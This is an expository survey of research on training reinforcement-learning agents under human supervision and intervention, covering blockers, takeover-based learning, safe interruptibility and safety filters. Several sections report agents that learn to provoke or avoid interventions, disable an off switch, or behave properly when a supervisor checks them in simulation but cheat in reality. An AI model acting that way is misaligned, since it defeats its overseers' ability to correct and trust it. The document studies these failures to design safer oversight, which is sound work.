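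A short run without catastrophes also can't show that catastrophes are extremely rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that needs its cars to crash less than once in 100 million miles. With ordinary random testing, the company must drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident of this. A perfect record over a day of Pong is good evidence that the blocker works in Pong, but it can't establish that level of reliability.

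### Which remedies researchers have tried

Saunders and colleagues ended their paper with a list of ways to make HIRL practical in more complex settings, and other researchers have since tested several of them.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) proposed agents and blockers that learn from less data. Its agent built a model of two small grid worlds and used it to plan moves. The agent's early behaviour was more varied than an ordinary agent's, which gave the blocker better examples. After 1,000 steps of human supervision, the blocker agreed with the person 89% of the time, compared with 78% for a blocker trained on an ordinary agent. With blockers in place, the planning agent had 7 catastrophes in one world and 22 in the other, compared with 54 and 157 for the ordinary agent. The blocker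 in the world with 22 catastrophes had caught every dangerous action in its test data, so a perfect test score does not guarantee that a blocker will prevent every catastrophe once the agent starts to behave differently.

Another proposal was to seek out catastrophes early, so that the supervisor sees more of them per hour. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in simulation by starting some episodes beside an obstacle and withholding the penalty for hitting it, so the agent kept making the mistake. The labelling took three to five hours per task. On a real robot, these collisions would cause the damage the method is meant to prevent.

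In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) simulated dangerous behaviour with a neural network trained on recordings. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring a virtual arena while trying not to fall off its edge, and the network learned to predict what they would see. The researchers then used it to generate videos of good and bad behaviour, which one person spent ten hours rating. The resulting agent was responsible for 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard one, even counting the falls of the people who made the recordings, which made up most of the total. Removing those falls from the training data did not make the finished agent noticeably less safe, so recordings of real accidents were apparently unnecessary for training the simulator. The method took 170 hours of human work, and the agent collected an average of two of the three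 apples its task required.

Uesato and colleagues applied the same idea to testing finished agents. They trained a network to predict failures from the crashes of earlier, weaker versions of an agent, then used it to choose the most difficult starting conditions. Their method found a failure in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in simulated driving, and 3,100 times fewer for a simulated humanoid. It depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to the earlier versions.

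Model-based learning could extend blocking to catastrophes that a last-moment correction can't prevent. Before each action, Xu and colleagues' system simulates the agent's next several steps and intervenes if a learned blocker recognises a catastrophe among them. They compared it with their own version of HIRL in a game where a puck has to reach a target without touching a forbidden area. HIRL prevented the catastrophes when the puck could stop within a single step, but failed when the puck, much like a car, needed more time to stop (about 13 steps from full speed). The system that looked ahead had almost no catastrophes even then. The comparison is somewhat unfair to human supervisors, because the labels marked only the forbidden area itself as unsafe. A person watching a heavy puck would brake earlier, and a blocker could learn from that.

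The remaining proposal is to let the supervisor rest and call them back when danger is near. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this in CoinRun, a game in which a badly judged jump ends in lava a few steps later. The researchers trained five agents and used the disagreement between their value estimates as a warning. This helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead but was less useful ten steps ahead. At ten decisions a second, even ten steps would give a supervisor only one second to respond.

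A theorem by Plaut and colleagues sets a more general limit. Their agent knows only that actions safe in one situation are probably safe in similar ones. In the worst case, an agent with only this knowledge that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and the agent knows in advance what kind of pattern to look for. The rule in Pong was simple enough, but nobody has shown that a careful driver's judgement follows such a simple pattern.

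## How does a takeover become a lesson for the agent?

When a supervisor takes the wheel, the car is safe for the moment, but the agent has not learned anything yet. A learning algorithm still has to use the record of the takeover to improve the agent's policy, and that record lacks one important fact.

### The outcome nobody saw

Suppose the car is heading for the stopped van and the agent proposes full throttle. The supervisor takes over, brakes and steers left. The record holds both actions but only one next state, which resulted from the supervisor's action. Nobody knows where the car would have been a tenth of a second later under full throttle, and Q-learning needs the next state under full throttle to correct the value of the agent's proposal. Peng and colleagues point out that replaying the rejected action to find out is not feasible in the real world, because it may be dangerous.

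What the agent can learn depends on which action the computer stores. If it stores only the executed action, the record is accurate, and the agent can learn that braking in that situation slows the car. But the record omits the agent's proposal of full throttle, so nothing directly lowers the value of that action. If full throttle had the highest value, the agent may well propose it again.

Storing only the agent's proposed action would be worse. If the agent proposed full throttle while the human braked, it would learn from the record that full throttle slows the car.

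Storing both the agent's proposed action and the human's action lets the algorithm compare them. The outcome of the proposed action is still unknown, so the algorithm needs some other way to lower that action's value. Most of the methods below differ in how they do this.

### Copying the correction

Imitation avoids the problem because it doesn't require a next state. The training data are pairs of a state and the supervisor's action, and the policy learns to produce that action in that state. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues first trained a driving policy on 10,000 steps of ordinary demonstrations. They then ran five rounds of supervised driving. In each round, they added about 2,000 steps of human control to the training data and retrained the policy on all of it. They discarded the data from the agent's own driving, including the proposed actions that had caused the takeovers.

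Goecks and colleagues used the same method to teach a simulated drone to land on a small platform, and updated the policy while the person was still supervising. Takeovers cover situations that demonstrations miss, and combining the two took 32% less data on average than demonstrations alone to reach the same performance.

Other imitation methods keep more of the recorded data. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression, which splits each run into stretches of human and robot control and gives the human stretches extra weight. The aim is to teach the robot to get through bottlenecks, the narrow parts of a task where it tends to fail.

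Expert Intervention Learning also learns from the timing of a takeover. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the method treats every state without a takeover as good enough, since the supervisor saw no need to act. The bad states begin shortly before the takeover and end shortly before the supervisor hands back control. This accounts for the delay between a mistake and the supervisor's reaction.

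Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, likewise argue that most interactive methods ignore the information in the steps where nobody intervened. They modeled how interventions come about so that the agent can learn from every step, whether or not someone intervenes, and report that a handful of interventions was enough to learn a policy.

Peng and colleagues object that HG-DAgger doesn't use the agent's own driving and that Intervention Weighted Regression does nothing to suppress the actions the supervisor rejected. They also object that Intervention Weighted Regression and Expert Intervention Learning correct each step in isolation, without considering how one action leads to the next. More fundamentally, a policy that only copies its supervisor cannot become better than the supervisor.

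### Comparing the two actions

Li and colleagues designed Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) to learn from both the human's and the agent's actions, without a reward. It trains two value functions and a policy.

The first value function, Q, gives each action a proxy value, a score that reflects the supervisor's preferences and not any reward. For every step of a takeover, training reduces the difference

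Q(s, proposed action) − Q(s, human action)

If full throttle has a proxy value of 0.6 and the supervisor's braking has 0.2, the difference is 0.4. Training pushes this difference below zero, so that braking ranks higher. The comparison doesn't use the next state, so it doesn't matter that the outcome of full throttle is missing.

Takeovers cover only a small part of the road, and the agent also needs values for everywhere else. HACO spreads the proxy values backwards with the same kind of update as Q-learning, but without the reward. The value of an executed action moves towards

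γ [ Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

where a′ is an action that the agent's policy π might choose in the next state s′. An action that leads to a highly valued state therefore gains value itself. The update uses only executed actions, whose next states are known.

The logarithmic term rewards entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different actions. The weight α sets how much this term counts. The term keeps the agent trying different actions as long as the supervisor doesn't object. Without the term, the agent might settle on a few actions early and seldom reach the states the supervisor prefers.

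The second value function, Q_int, estimates the cost of future takeovers. Each takeover incurs a cost C, and the estimate spreads backwards in the usual way:

Q_int(s,a) = C(s,a) + γ Q_int(s′,a′)

With a γ of 0.99, a takeover with a cost of 1.8 adds about 1.5 to the estimated cost of an action 20 steps earlier. Finally, HACO trains the policy to choose actions with a high proxy value and a low takeover cost, while keeping the policy's entropy high.

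### What a takeover should cost

Li and colleagues tried the obvious choice, a penalty of 1 for every takeover, and the trained car never left its starting point. They ran the test in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates new road layouts automatically.

They blame the supervisor's reaction time. If a takeover comes late and the agent is already correcting itself, a constant penalty punishes the correction. The agent then gets similar penalties for good and bad driving, and can't learn to drive.

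HACO therefore makes the cost depend on how far the two actions disagree:

C = 1 − cos(proposed action, human action)

For example, each action might be two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering (positive is left) and one for the pedals (positive is throttle). Suppose the agent proposes full throttle straight ahead, (0, 1), and the supervisor brakes and steers left, (0.6, −0.8). The cosine of the angle between these actions is −0.8, and the cost of the takeover is one minus the cosine, or 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If the agent has already switched to proposing (0.6, −0.8) as well, the cost is zero.

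The agent receives this penalty only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the action the agent proposed at that step triggered the intervention, so the agent should learn to avoid that action. A 20-step takeover therefore brings the same penalty as a one-step takeover that starts with the same disagreement.

The cosine compares only the direction of the two actions, so an agent that brakes lightly gets no penalty even if the supervisor brakes as hard as possible. If the agent is already correcting itself when the supervisor takes over, it also gets no penalty for the earlier decision that caused the trouble.

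Because each takeover produces a single cost, the supervisor's habits also affect what the agent learns. When supervisors intervened rarely and drove for long stretches, the trained agent completed 40% of its test drives, compared with 83% when they intervened often. Li and colleagues ran this test and the one with the constant cost only once each, but the constant cost had a large effect, reducing the success rate from 83% to zero and leaving the car parked.

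Agents trained with HACO also learn the supervisors' caution. The supervisors typically rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

### Fixed labels instead of a comparison

HACO's comparison has no natural stopping point, because training can always widen the gap between the two values. Peng and colleagues' method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), gives them fixed targets instead: +1 for the supervisor's action and −1 for the rejected proposal. For each step of a takeover, training reduces

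(Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, proposed action) + 1)²

In the same takeover, the agent might assign a value of 0.2 to the supervisor's braking and 0.6 to its own proposal of full throttle. The targets are +1 for braking and −1 for full throttle, so the squared errors are (−0.8)² = 0.64 and 1.6² = 2.56, for a total of 3.2. Most of the error comes from full throttle, so training lowers its value more strongly than it raises the value of braking. As training continues, both values approach their targets.

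PVP also spreads these values to the rest of the drive, without using a reward. The value of each executed action moves towards γ times the highest value available in the next state. If γ is 0.99 and the car was holding its speed in the step before the takeover, holding speed gets a value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The action ten steps before the takeover gets about 0.90.

These values are high for a car on its way to a collision because the update is calculated as if the agent will take the best known action next, which is now to brake. The takeover therefore teaches the agent to brake where the supervisor braked, even if that was late. The agent will brake earlier only if the neural network also gives braking a high value in similar states farther from the van.

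Takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, so human control makes up a shrinking share of the training data. If the records contain 36,000 steps of the agent's driving and 4,000 steps of human control, a random batch of 100 steps will include about ten human ones. Peng and colleagues found that agents trained this way sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, although the supervisor had shown them several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so the records contained few examples of it. PVP therefore keeps human and agent driving in separate buffers and takes half of each batch from each, much as Lipton and colleagues did with their store of dangerous states.

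Peng and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time, in MetaDrive and in CARLA, another driving simulator.

| Version of PVP | Simulator | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | CARLA | 73% |
| No balancing of the two buffers | CARLA | 33% |
| Agent's own driving discarded | CARLA | 33% |
| HACO's comparison instead of fixed labels | CARLA | 27% |
| Random component in the agent's actions | CARLA | 20% |
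| Full method | MetaDrive | 86% |
| Values not spread beyond the takeovers | MetaDrive | 22% |

Each altered version seems to have been run only once, so their ranking means little, but every change lowered performance by at least 40 percentage points. The result for the agent's own driving is evidence against HG-DAgger's practice of discarding that driving. The agent's driving shows which states follow from which actions, and the supervisor's choice not to intervene implies approval. When training used HACO's comparison, the values of extreme human actions kept growing, and the agent quickly learned to copy them.

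Adding the simulator's own reward to PVP did not help either. The success rate was 47% in CARLA and 76% in MetaDrive, both lower than without a reward. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what the supervisors wanted.

### Agents that provoke takeovers

An agent that gains from takeovers may learn to cause them. When Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost from HACO, the trained car drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives. During training, driving towards the edge had made the supervisor take over and demonstrate a recovery. The recovery received a high proxy value, which spread back to the actions that had brought the car to the edge. An agent can learn this without intending to exploit the supervisor.

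The underlying error is that the proxy value describes the mixed policy of agent and supervisor. Driving at the edge of the road is fairly safe under that policy because the supervisor always steers the car back. In testing there is no supervisor, so the car drives off it.

Peng and colleagues met the same problem when they tried a simpler design that gave a reward of +1 for each step under human control. They could not give the rejected proposals a reward of −1, because each reward has to be paired with a next state. The agent learned to drive badly so that the supervisor always had control. With a γ of 0.99, permanent human control is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points, while a car that drives perfectly by itself earns nothing.

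PVP's labels avoid this because they attach to actions, not to who is in control. The agent can get the same +1 by braking itself, and it gets −1 if it provokes the supervisor with full throttle. It still has some incentive to seek takeovers, since values are highest near states where a supervisor has demonstrated an action. In the experiments, however, takeovers became rarer as training went on.

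For robots that also have a reward for completing the task, *Q-OIL* adds a small bonus to every step under human control, to draw the robot's exploration towards what the person did. With a single value function, a bonus of 0.5 would give the action just before the takeover a value of 0.495, even though that action is often what made the person step in.

The method therefore trains two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward. The second includes the bonus and guides the policy, but it takes its estimate of future reward from the first. As a result, the bonus raises the value of the human's action but not of the actions that came before it. The bonus also loses influence as takeovers become rarer, so no one has to switch it off.

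In a toy problem on a 20-by-20 grid, the single-function version spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before it reached the goal. In simulated robot tasks, the two-function version worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-function version got worse as the bonus grew. A simulated supervisor took over in these tests, but the spreading follows directly from the update rule, so it should also occur with human supervisors.

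### Learning from the timing alone

HACO and PVP both assume that the supervisor's action is better than the one it replaced. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning, and in *Q-OIL*'s study of human supervisors, 30% of takeovers left the robot farther from its goal than before.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) rely on when people intervene rather than what they do. They argue that a mistake is often easier to notice than to correct. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copied the driver would learn to make emergency stops, when it should learn to avoid the situations that require them.

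One method gives the action just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then learns to avoid interventions. The supervisor's actions also go into the replay buffer, as further experience with no special label. Because the agent had control until the intervention, the state that followed the penalised action is known.

In the case of the car and the van, the penalty spreads back to earlier moments until it reaches one where some available action avoids an intervention. If braking two seconds earlier would have prevented the takeover, the agent can learn to brake then. In this respect RLIF improves on PVP, which rewards the agent for braking where the supervisor did.

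In simulation, RLIF produced agents far better than their supervisors. One test used a two-legged walker and a scale on which a near-optimal controller scores 100. With a supervisor that scored about 20 by itself, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. But the supervisor was a program that decided when to intervene by consulting a separate, much better judge of the walker's actions. When it intervened at random, RLIF's score dropped to 19. The agent had learned from the judge's assessments, so these results apply to people only if they are good at noticing mistakes.

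Some evidence for this comes from a real robot arm, which learned in 20 minutes, with a person intervening, to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. In *Q-OIL*, however, four people supervised two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available.

Inconsistent timing may be part of the reason. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At ten decisions a second, 3.3 seconds covers 33 actions, any of which might get the −1.

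Zhang and colleagues respond by estimating the whole range of returns an action might bring, instead of only the average. The range is wide if similar actions sometimes lead to an intervention and sometimes don't. The robot considers several candidate actions and takes the one whose poorer outcomes are least bad. This method's success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's. In a task where a robot arm arranges boxes, training without this cautious choice of actions led to an average of 28 more unsafe events, such as the arm leaving the workspace.

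RLIF's reward also has a loophole. A parked car that never causes an intervention earns 0, the highest possible score, so a supervisor who intervenes only in emergencies could teach the car to stay parked. The supervisor therefore has to intervene when the car makes no progress as well as when it is in danger.

### Predicting the missing outcome

The remaining approach is to estimate what the rejected action would have done. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a model that predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating the proposed action. The supervisor sees this path as a row of dots on the screen and takes over if it leads to a collision or off the road.

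The computer then pairs the supervisor's action with the rejected one, not only in the current state but also in the first few predicted states. If the agent proposed full throttle towards the van and the supervisor braked, the agent learns to prefer braking here and also one, two, three and four steps farther along the path it would have taken. One decision by the supervisor thus produces several lessons, some of them about dangerous places the car never reached. For each pair, training reduces

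−log σ( β log π(human action|s) − β log π(proposed action|s) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the supervisor's action becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The agent also imitates the supervisor's driving directly.

Predicting too few states leaves the most dangerous part of the path out of the lessons, but predicting too many makes the lessons wrong, because the supervisor's action was a response to the current state. Gentle braking may be right 25 metres from the van but useless at 15. Four steps worked best in MetaDrive, which is 0.4 seconds, or about four metres at 36 km/h.

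Cai and colleagues also tested how much the rejected action contributes, using a trained program as the supervisor. The full method succeeded in 81% of test drives. Success fell to 38% when random actions replaced the rejected ones and to 42% with imitation alone, which is good evidence for storing the rejected action. Imitation was also needed, since learning from preferences alone succeeded in 4% of drives.

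With a human supervisor, the newer method reached 76% after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for PVP. Takeovers in this comparison came in one-second blocks, which favors the newer method. Peng and Zhou worked on both methods.

All of these tests took place in simulation, where the program could predict the car's path by running the simulator ahead, which is impossible with a real car. Cai and colleagues therefore also tried a simple formula for the car's motion that treats all other road users as stationary, and the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. Over one second, that assumption is exact for a parked van and tolerable for slow traffic, but it is less accurate for a cyclist, who covers more than five metres at 20 km/h.

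## Does being overruled distort what the agent learns?

A supervised agent learns while someone prevents its worst mistakes, but it may later have to act alone. It may come to rely on being rescued, like the agents that provoked takeovers. It may also learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, even if its task is there. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so trips outside earn only 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

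### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy:

π_interrupted(a|s) = θ I(s) π_safe(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π_agent(a|s)

Here I(s) indicates whether state s calls for an interruption, and π_safe is what the machine does during one, such as braking. The factor θ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect. It must stay below 1 but may approach it over time.

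Under the usual conditions for convergence, they prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a closely related algorithm, Sarsa, is not. Sarsa uses the next action the machine actually takes, a′, where Q-learning uses the best one available:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

If a person keeps shutting the robot down outside, the next action a′ in Sarsa's update is usually "stay switched off", so the learned value of going outside falls. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa that takes a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the robot did something else.

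### Four ways to learn on the same street

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any change in an agent's actions, whether it comes from a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states S, actions A, transition probabilities P_S, rewards R and a discount factor γ. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one element:

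(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

P_A(a|π,s) is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is π(a|s). Since P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

Consider a road with three states: a junction, a main street with a stopped van, and a side street. On the main street, the car gets 10 points for passing the van fast, 6 for passing slowly and 0 for stopping. The detour through the side street is worth 4. Passing fast is dangerous, but the designers forgot to penalise near misses. A supervisor therefore turns nearly every fast pass into a stop, letting just enough through for the agent to learn what they pay. Ignoring discounting, four learning methods end up with these policies:

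| Method | Choice at the junction | Proposal on the main street | Points per supervised trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Main street | Fast | About 0 |
| Sarsa with the proposed next action | Main street | Fast | About 0 |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Side street | Fast | 4 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Main street | Slow | 6 |

Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max Q(s′,a′) ]

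where E is the average over possible next states. P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without a supervisor. The agent values the main street at 10 points, proposes a fast pass on every trip and almost always has to stop. Without the supervisor it would speed past the van. It has learned neither to avoid the supervisor nor to share the supervisor's standards.

Sarsa reaches the same policy if its update uses the agent's proposed next action. If the update uses the executed action instead, Sarsa learns that the main street ends in a stop worth 0 points, and the car takes the side street. On the main street, the car would still propose a fast pass, because a fast pass is worth 10 points when it is executed. This version of Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for the one it is about to trigger. Langlois and Everitt also show that this version's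 equations sometimes have no solution.

Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by their total points. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those that score best. On this street they find the slow pass the supervisor wanted, but only because the supervisor sees every attempt.

Langlois and Everitt tested a case where the agent could fool the supervisor. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and a flaw in the reward gave it an extra point for cheating in either place. Before each real attempt, the supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent lost 3 points. Each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Sarsa with proposed actions tried to cheat in reality and lost points. Sarsa with executed actions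 chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy behaved properly in the simulation and cheated in reality, which scored highest. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that ignored the supervisor may be preferable despite their low scores, because they expose the flaw in the reward.

Sarsa with proposed actions ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, even though it is on-policy. An earlier explanation, that off-policy algorithms ignore interventions and on-policy algorithms adapt to them, therefore also needs correcting.

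### An action the supervisor always blocks

The convergence proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and a blocked proposal doesn't count as a trial. Langlois and Everitt point out that occasional random proposals are therefore not enough when someone else can change them. If the supervisor blocks every fast pass, the Q value of a fast pass never changes. An agent that starts with that value at 0 settles on passing slowly, while one that starts with it at 20 proposes a fast pass forever. In a neural network, training on other states also changes the value, so it could end up almost anywhere.

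This is why Orseau and Armstrong keep θ below 1. In one of their schedules, θ is 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and the agent picks a random action with probability 1/√n. On the hundredth visit, one interruption in ten fails to take effect. Suppose the state is a point just behind the van, where acceleration is one of three possible actions. The probability that the car accelerates on the nth visit is then at least

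1/√n × 1/√n × 1/3 = 1/(3n)

Over a million visits this adds up to about five collisions, and the total grows without limit. That may be acceptable for a robot that gets wet, but not for a car that might hit a pedestrian. The theorem that interruptions leave no lasting bias applies to an agent that still experiences everything, so it doesn't cover an agent whose supervisor never lets a catastrophe happen.

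Such an agent needs another source of information about danger. Saunders and colleagues penalise each blocked action. Suppose that the computer stores the blocked action with a penalty c, together with the state s′ that followed the supervisor's replacement. If the replacement earned a reward r, the two actions move towards these values:

- blocked action: −c + γ V(s′)
- replacement: r + γ V(s′)

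V(s′) is the value of the next state. The blocked action ranks below its replacement whenever −c is less than r, so the penalty doesn't have to match the real harm. But the agent can't learn how to weigh a small risk of collision against a long delay from a penalty chosen only to get the ranking right. The fixed labels of +1 and −1 in Peng and colleagues' method have the same limitation.

Penalties and labels also cover only the situations that the supervisor and the agent reached. A car whose supervisor always braked 20 metres from the van has never been five metres away. If it gets that close after training, its behaviour depends on how well the network generalises. The Road Runner blocker failed where its data had a similar gap.

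### Learning only to avoid interventions

A penalty for interventions also makes them part of the task again. The results on safe interruptibility assume that the reward depends only on the state and the executed action, so they don't apply when the agent loses points for being overruled.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines agents whose only goal is to avoid interventions. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a landing craft whenever it descended too quickly near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, which penalises the action before each intervention, learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

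To explain this, they describe each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and those with the fewest interventions form one of its faces. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, this face shrinks to a single point, the best policy. But if the supervisor objects to only one bad action, the face is large and contains many useless policies.

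Their remedy is to start from a policy, π₀, that already encodes some knowledge of the task, and to penalise departures from it. When this second penalty is small, the agent in effect chooses among the policies that avoid interventions by using log π₀(a|s) as its reward. If π₀ assigns probability 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to staying parked, these actions earn about −0.1 and −2.3 points per step, so staying parked no longer earns a perfect score. The method improved policies across a range of supervisors, particularly those who intervened rarely or uninformatively. It can't help much if π₀ mostly stays parked.

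### When an agent should take interventions into account

An agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt showed this in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made 90% of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that learned from the actions it proposed left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. The evolution strategy and a version of Sarsa that learned from the actions actually executed avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

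Designers can account for both hardware faults and a supervisor's interventions if they record them differently. When a worn steering motor turns the wheels only half as far as the agent commands, the computer can store the commanded angle, so that Q-learning treats the motor as part of the environment and learns to command a larger angle. When a supervisor steers, the computer should store the executed action instead, so that the agent learns nothing about the supervisor's habits. This method works only if the designers can tell the two causes apart, and only for changes that depend on the agent's policy in the current state.

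Protection that stays in place after training needs a different approach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats a safety filter, such as a shield, as part of the agent's environment and proves that the filtered agent can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots keep the same filter in training and in use, and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. However, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. A car trained with a human supervisor could have the same problem once the supervisor is gone.

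An override can also cause trouble without changing what the agent has learned. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that had to avoid other aircraft with incomplete information. Its policy had a memory that summarised earlier observations. During an override, this memory kept updating based on manoeuvres the policy hadn't chosen, and the drone was more likely to collide after it regained control. The best of three redesigned policies, which received information about the interruption, reduced these later collisions by 74%.

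### Steps the agent did not choose

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm for training robots, is one of these. It doesn't pick the action with the highest Q value. It makes actions more probable if they led to better results than expected, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. In its simplest form, such an algorithm changes the policy in the direction

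Σ ∇ log π(a|s) × return

where the sum runs over the recorded steps and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more probable.

This works only if the agent chose the recorded actions. Suppose that near the van the agent brakes with probability 0.2 and accelerates with probability 0.8, and that one parameter controls the balance. For that parameter, ∇ log π is 0.8 for braking and −0.2 for acceleration. If the return has nothing to do with this choice, the agent's own actions cancel out on average:

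0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0

If a supervisor takes over at this point and always brakes, every record contributes 0.8 times the return. The agent then learns to brake more if the trip went well and less if it went badly, even if it went badly for an unrelated reason several streets later. PPO reduces this error by comparing the return with an estimate of the expected return, but does not remove it.

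The usual correction weights each step by the probability that the agent would take the action, divided by the probability that the supervisor would. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that this ratio is undefined for a controller that always chooses the same steering angle in a given state, because there is no spread of probabilities to divide by. For a human supervisor, the probabilities are unknown.

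In *Safety Filtering While Training*, on-policy algorithms instead store the agent's proposed action, as if the filter were part of the environment. Daneshmand and colleagues count this as a source of bias too, but it adds only noise if a takeover begins before the agent proposes anything. The agent's proposals then can't affect the return, so their contributions cancel on average, as in the sum above. The noise can still slow learning.

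Daneshmand and colleagues' own method, SafeExplorer, leaves these steps out of the sum:

Σ over steps the agent controlled: ∇ log π(a|s) × return

The probability of a drive is the product of one factor for each action and one for each change of state. Only the factors for the agent's own actions depend on its parameters, so only those steps belong in the sum used to compute the update. The rewards that follow a takeover still count towards the return. This provably gives an unbiased update for the combined performance of agent and supervisor, whatever the supervisor does while in control.

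The drawback is that the agent no longer learns how to act in the situations where it lost control. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives the same loss of learning signal and describes training the agent to imitate the intervening policy as a common remedy. SafeExplorer does this too, but imitates only successful recoveries. It also calculates the value of a recovery directly. The agent earns no reward while another controller is in charge, so a successful recovery of k steps is worth γᵏ times the value of the state where the agent regains control. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a recovery of 159 steps, the average for one of the robots, is worth about 20% of that value. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid long recoveries, even without an explicit penalty.

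### How many falls SafeExplorer prevented

The researchers tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Go1 robot dog. They trained each robot ten times with different random seeds. An automatic controller stood in for a human supervisor and took over when the robot's height and tilt strayed too far from an upright stance. The permitted range widened as training went on.

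| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Falls while training the recovery controller | Reduction including those falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 168 | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

The recovery controller also had to learn by falling thousands of times, and for Ant, most of the total falls happened during its training. A human supervisor would not need this training, but teams can reuse a finished controller in many training runs without repeating those falls.

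PPO had no protection, so these ratios reflect the benefits of both the recovery controller and the corrected update. Two other ways of learning with the same controller led to 1,298 and 1,135 falls on HalfCheetah, and both led to more falls on Ant than unprotected PPO. A constrained method with no recovery controller led to about as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it earned less than half as much reward on Ant and led to more than 37,000 falls on Go1.

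The experiments support SafeExplorer's combination of changes more strongly than the bias correction alone, which leaves out the supervisor's steps. With only that correction, HalfCheetah earned less reward than with any other version of the method. A version that kept the supervisor's steps and lacked the other improvements had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full method. On Ant, where about 9% of recoveries ended in a fall, copying only the successful recoveries made the largest difference. All ten runs of the full method reached the target reward, compared with at most two of ten for any version without this selective copying.

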